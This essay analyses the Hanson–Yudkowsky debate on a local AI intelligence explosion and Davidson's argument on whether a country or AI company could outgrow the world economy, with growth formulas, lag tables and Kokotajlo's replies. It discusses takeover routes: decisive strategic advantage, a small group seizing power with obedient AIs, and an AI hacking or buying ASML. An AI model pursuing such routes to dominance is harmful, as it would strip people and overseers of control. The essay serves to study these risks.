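In 2014 Hanson reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and objected to what he called a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat. Within weeks or so, the machine can easily take over the world. If we measure power in people, the machine's odds against the rest of the world rise from about 1:8 billion to better than 1:1, an increase of nearly ten orders of magnitude.

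Hanson expected machines to become better than people at nearly all mental tasks eventually, and thought they might greatly speed up economic growth. He doubted only that growth could be so uneven. His argument had five premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do many mental tasks, and brains and computers both get it by combining many specialised parts, or modules. There is no single place to improve it.
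2. A project that out-innovated the world in many subjects would need much better versions of thousands of modules, which is too much work for a project even of the size that built nuclear weapons or rockets.
3. A system's overall design, or architecture, matters less than getting many details right, and good ideas usually have to wait for cheaper hardware.
4. Everyone else is trying to innovate too, and any feedback that speeds up the project's work speeds up theirs almost as much.
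5. A project that keeps its improvements secret stops others from building on them, but gives up revenue that it needs in order to grow.

If these are all true, one project can't innovate faster than the rest of the world, and so can't outgrow it. Hanson compared the fear of a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and imagining a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and was spread across thousands of places.

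A commenter pointed out that no blacksmith took over the world through industry, but Europe more or less did. If AI firms are like blacksmiths, some will get rich. If they are more like countries, a few may dominate together, and if they are like continents, one could win everything. We can't tell from Hanson's comparison which of these an AI firm resembles.

Another commenter argued that a system could skip most of the work by asking better questions. Hospitals already had soap when Ignaz Semmelweis worked out that doctors were infecting their patients, and shipping containers required no new physics. But others can easily copy such ideas, so they explain sudden progress better than a lasting lead for one project.

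AI progress since 2014 has weakened the premise about modules more than the others. The transformer, a single and fairly simple kind of neural network, can now learn a huge range of tasks, and better training improves its performance on many of them at once. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 attempt to score both men's predictions, grants that simple designs generalise well, though it found no clear prediction of this by Yudkowsky in their debate. It also faults Hanson for thinking well of Cyc, a hand-entered database of facts, which language models have overtaken at nearly everything.

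The other premises have held up better. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind as clever as a person's. According to the score sheet, deep learning instead took off in 2012 when researchers ran an old method on much faster chips, and later models improved through hundreds of small changes. Kaplan's recent statement that algorithms have driven most of the latest gains weakens the claim that ideas must wait for hardware. It is less of a problem for the claim that progress comes from many small improvements, since better algorithms can be the sum of such improvements.

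Yudkowsky also expected, wrongly, that improvements would stay inside the project that made them, because different AI projects used incompatible designs. Nearly all leading projects came to use transformers, so an improvement made for text often helps with speech or images. Researchers can also average the weights of two related image models to get a working blend of both.

So far, the leaders have not shaken off their pursuers:

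| Who is behind | Average or typical lag |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Open-weight models, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, in cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The figures for the Chinese lag, open-weight models overall (which anyone can download and run) and cyber capabilities all come from Epoch AI. The four-month figure may be too low, since *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests with private questions.

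Keeping improvements secret now looks likely to lose a laboratory less revenue than Hanson assumed, because it can sell its model's work without sharing the model or its training methods. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that companies try to protect such knowledge, but rivals can still learn from a model's answers.

Hanson's conclusion is also less reassuring now, because he was arguing against a project with tiny resources, and OpenAI alone used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its computing power would have to outgrow everyone else's combined by only about one order of magnitude to equal it. Even if Hanson is right that a basement project can't take over the world, his argument may be of little help in judging whether a company like OpenAI could.

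In a 2023 restatement of his view, quoted in *While I’ve written on this many times before*, Hanson pointed out that large parts of the world had grown together in earlier economic transitions. There have been very few such transitions, so the historical evidence is limited. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his explanation that growth is usually steady because each innovation is tiny compared with the world economy. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of single, large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

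### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country starts with far more than a basement project. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. The idea depends on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, which could happen once AI lets output pay for more labour. Davidson uses the formula

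Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is the time in years and k sets how strongly size affects growth. An economy of size Y grows at a rate of kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Under ordinary exponential growth, by contrast, two economies with the same growth rate keep the same shares for ever.

Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40 units of output and don't trade or copy each other. Each grows at a yearly rate of k = 0.001 per unit of its own output, so they begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years, the larger has reached 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 units and the smaller 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100.

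| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 2.25 |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 6 |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 13.5 |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 51 |

The formula predicts that the larger economy becomes infinite after 16.7 years, so it must fail before then. Davidson's argument requires only a large acceleration in growth. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If both economies follow the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once economies double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's and produces over 99% of their combined output.

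The first difficulty is that countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. If the United States went its own way with 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies have just about that much. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%.

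Davidson thinks the United States might produce more than half of world output on its own if it leads in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%, and he applies the same increase to the United States. Multiplying America's 25% share by eight would give an impossible 200%, so he multiplies the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's instead. This raises the ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of about 70%.

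A check using odds supports this step. Britain's odds rose 8.6-fold, from 1/99 to 8/92, slightly more than the eightfold rise in its share. Multiplying America's odds of 1/3 by 8.6 gives 2.9, or a share of 74%. But Britain's history is weak evidence that a country with a quarter of the world economy could make the same relative gain, because Britain took four centuries, started from almost nothing and never came near half of world output.

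One objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised firms in several countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what those firms know if it stopped trading with them. Davidson is not convinced by this objection. He suggests that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave their shares unchanged. A gradual separation would reduce output less, and a country that expected its economy to double every year might accept a few bad months.

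Much depends on whether cutting off trade reduces both sides' output by the same proportion. If a country with 60% of world output fell to a third of its size and the others fell only to two thirds, it would produce 20% of the original world total and they would produce 27%. Its share would then be 43%, and the others would be on course to outgrow it. Davidson's conclusion seems right for a leader that can replace what it imports, but a leader that can't might lose its majority by cutting off trade.

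He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Everyone else can copy the discoveries that the leader has to make. China's DeepSeek-R1 model drew on American training methods, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped others build similar systems. Competitors can also take a robot apart to learn how it works. Firms in the leading country would have strong reasons to sell abroad, because AI needs factories, materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory, and the robots they built would be in Germany.

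A government could ban such sales, but this would make its country poorer in the short run. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this could happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to shut out authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the economy.

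People might also refuse to form a winning bloc because they worry that part of it would later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doesn't expect this worry to stop them, mainly because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government can prevent its own country from splitting up.

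### How quickly laggards could copy

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that people copy technology at human speed. If one country's AIs make progress 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers will still need months or years to buy a product, take it apart and learn to make it, and by then it will be obsolete. Spying would also get harder because no human employee would know the important secrets. He thought even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

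Davidson answered that copying should speed up as much as inventing, because a copier starts with more clues and would also have AI. The disagreement then narrowed to how good the laggards' AI would be. Davidson conceded that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lag might mean a gap of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute, and that German firms using Chinese AI might be too slow to catch up. But software progress would eventually level off, and if building up industry took many more years, the laggards would have time to get equally good AI and use it.

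Kokotajlo had earlier found a mistake in a similar argument of his own about decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which is enough of a lead to take over the world. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, so it is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

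He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks a lot.

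Chinese AI is currently seven months behind American AI. If the leader's progress became 100 times as fast and the lag stayed at seven months, the lag would equal 58 years of progress at today's pace. If the laggard sped up equally and stayed the same amount of progress behind, the lag would shrink to about two days. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore strong if the leader makes nearly all its own discoveries and others lack comparable AI, and weak if most progress is public. The lags measured so far support Davidson's worry about copying, but they come from a period in which people still did much of the research and companies sold their best models widely.

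### From a large share to dominance

Even 99% of world output might not let a country impose its will on the rest. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson called this an oversight in the original argument but replied that such a large economic lead would probably bring technology that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they were used. That is possible, but the country would then achieve dominance by military rather than peaceful means.

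A country could also use space to make an economic lead last. With enough raw materials, a country that captured all the Sun's energy might increase its output by nine orders of magnitude, but growth in output does not necessarily raise a country's share. If a country with 60% of world output claimed 60% of the Sun's energy and others claimed the rest, its odds would still be 60 to 40, or 1.5. To reach 99.9%, it would have to claim nearly all the energy before others could, which would raise its odds by 2.8 orders of magnitude.

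Forethought leaves open whether the first country to arrive could do this. Others would see the danger and might resist, although the leader could try to reassure them by promising to respect their territory. Davidson is more confident that space could make an existing lead permanent. A country might reach 90% of world output through better technology. When technology stops improving, the others will catch up and its share will fall, unless it has already claimed 90% of the solar system's energy. In that case, the others could copy all its machines but would have only 10% of the energy to run them.

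Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital. He values the world's total at about $400 trillion. If the company bought $1 trillion worth and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion. If everyone else's capital stayed the same, the company's would rise from 1/400 of theirs to 1.28 times theirs, or 56% of the new total.

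At first he thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double only about once a year just after AI matched human abilities. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that the calculation should start after a software explosion, when AI would be much better at designing machines. He came to think the outcome more plausible, but still thought it probably wouldn't happen. The scenarios he found most plausible involve a lead of about six months and $250 billion of capital. To overtake $400 trillion in that time, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

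Existing companies might demand a large part of the gains in return for their help. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could refuse a bad offer and wait six months for a rival AI company to catch up. Kokotajlo thought an AI far ahead of everyone else could hack ASML, buy it or hire away its suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in its employees' heads, and that rebuilding its factories from suppliers' parts would take many months. An AI company with a six-month lead could lose it in that time unless it could also stop its rivals from catching up.
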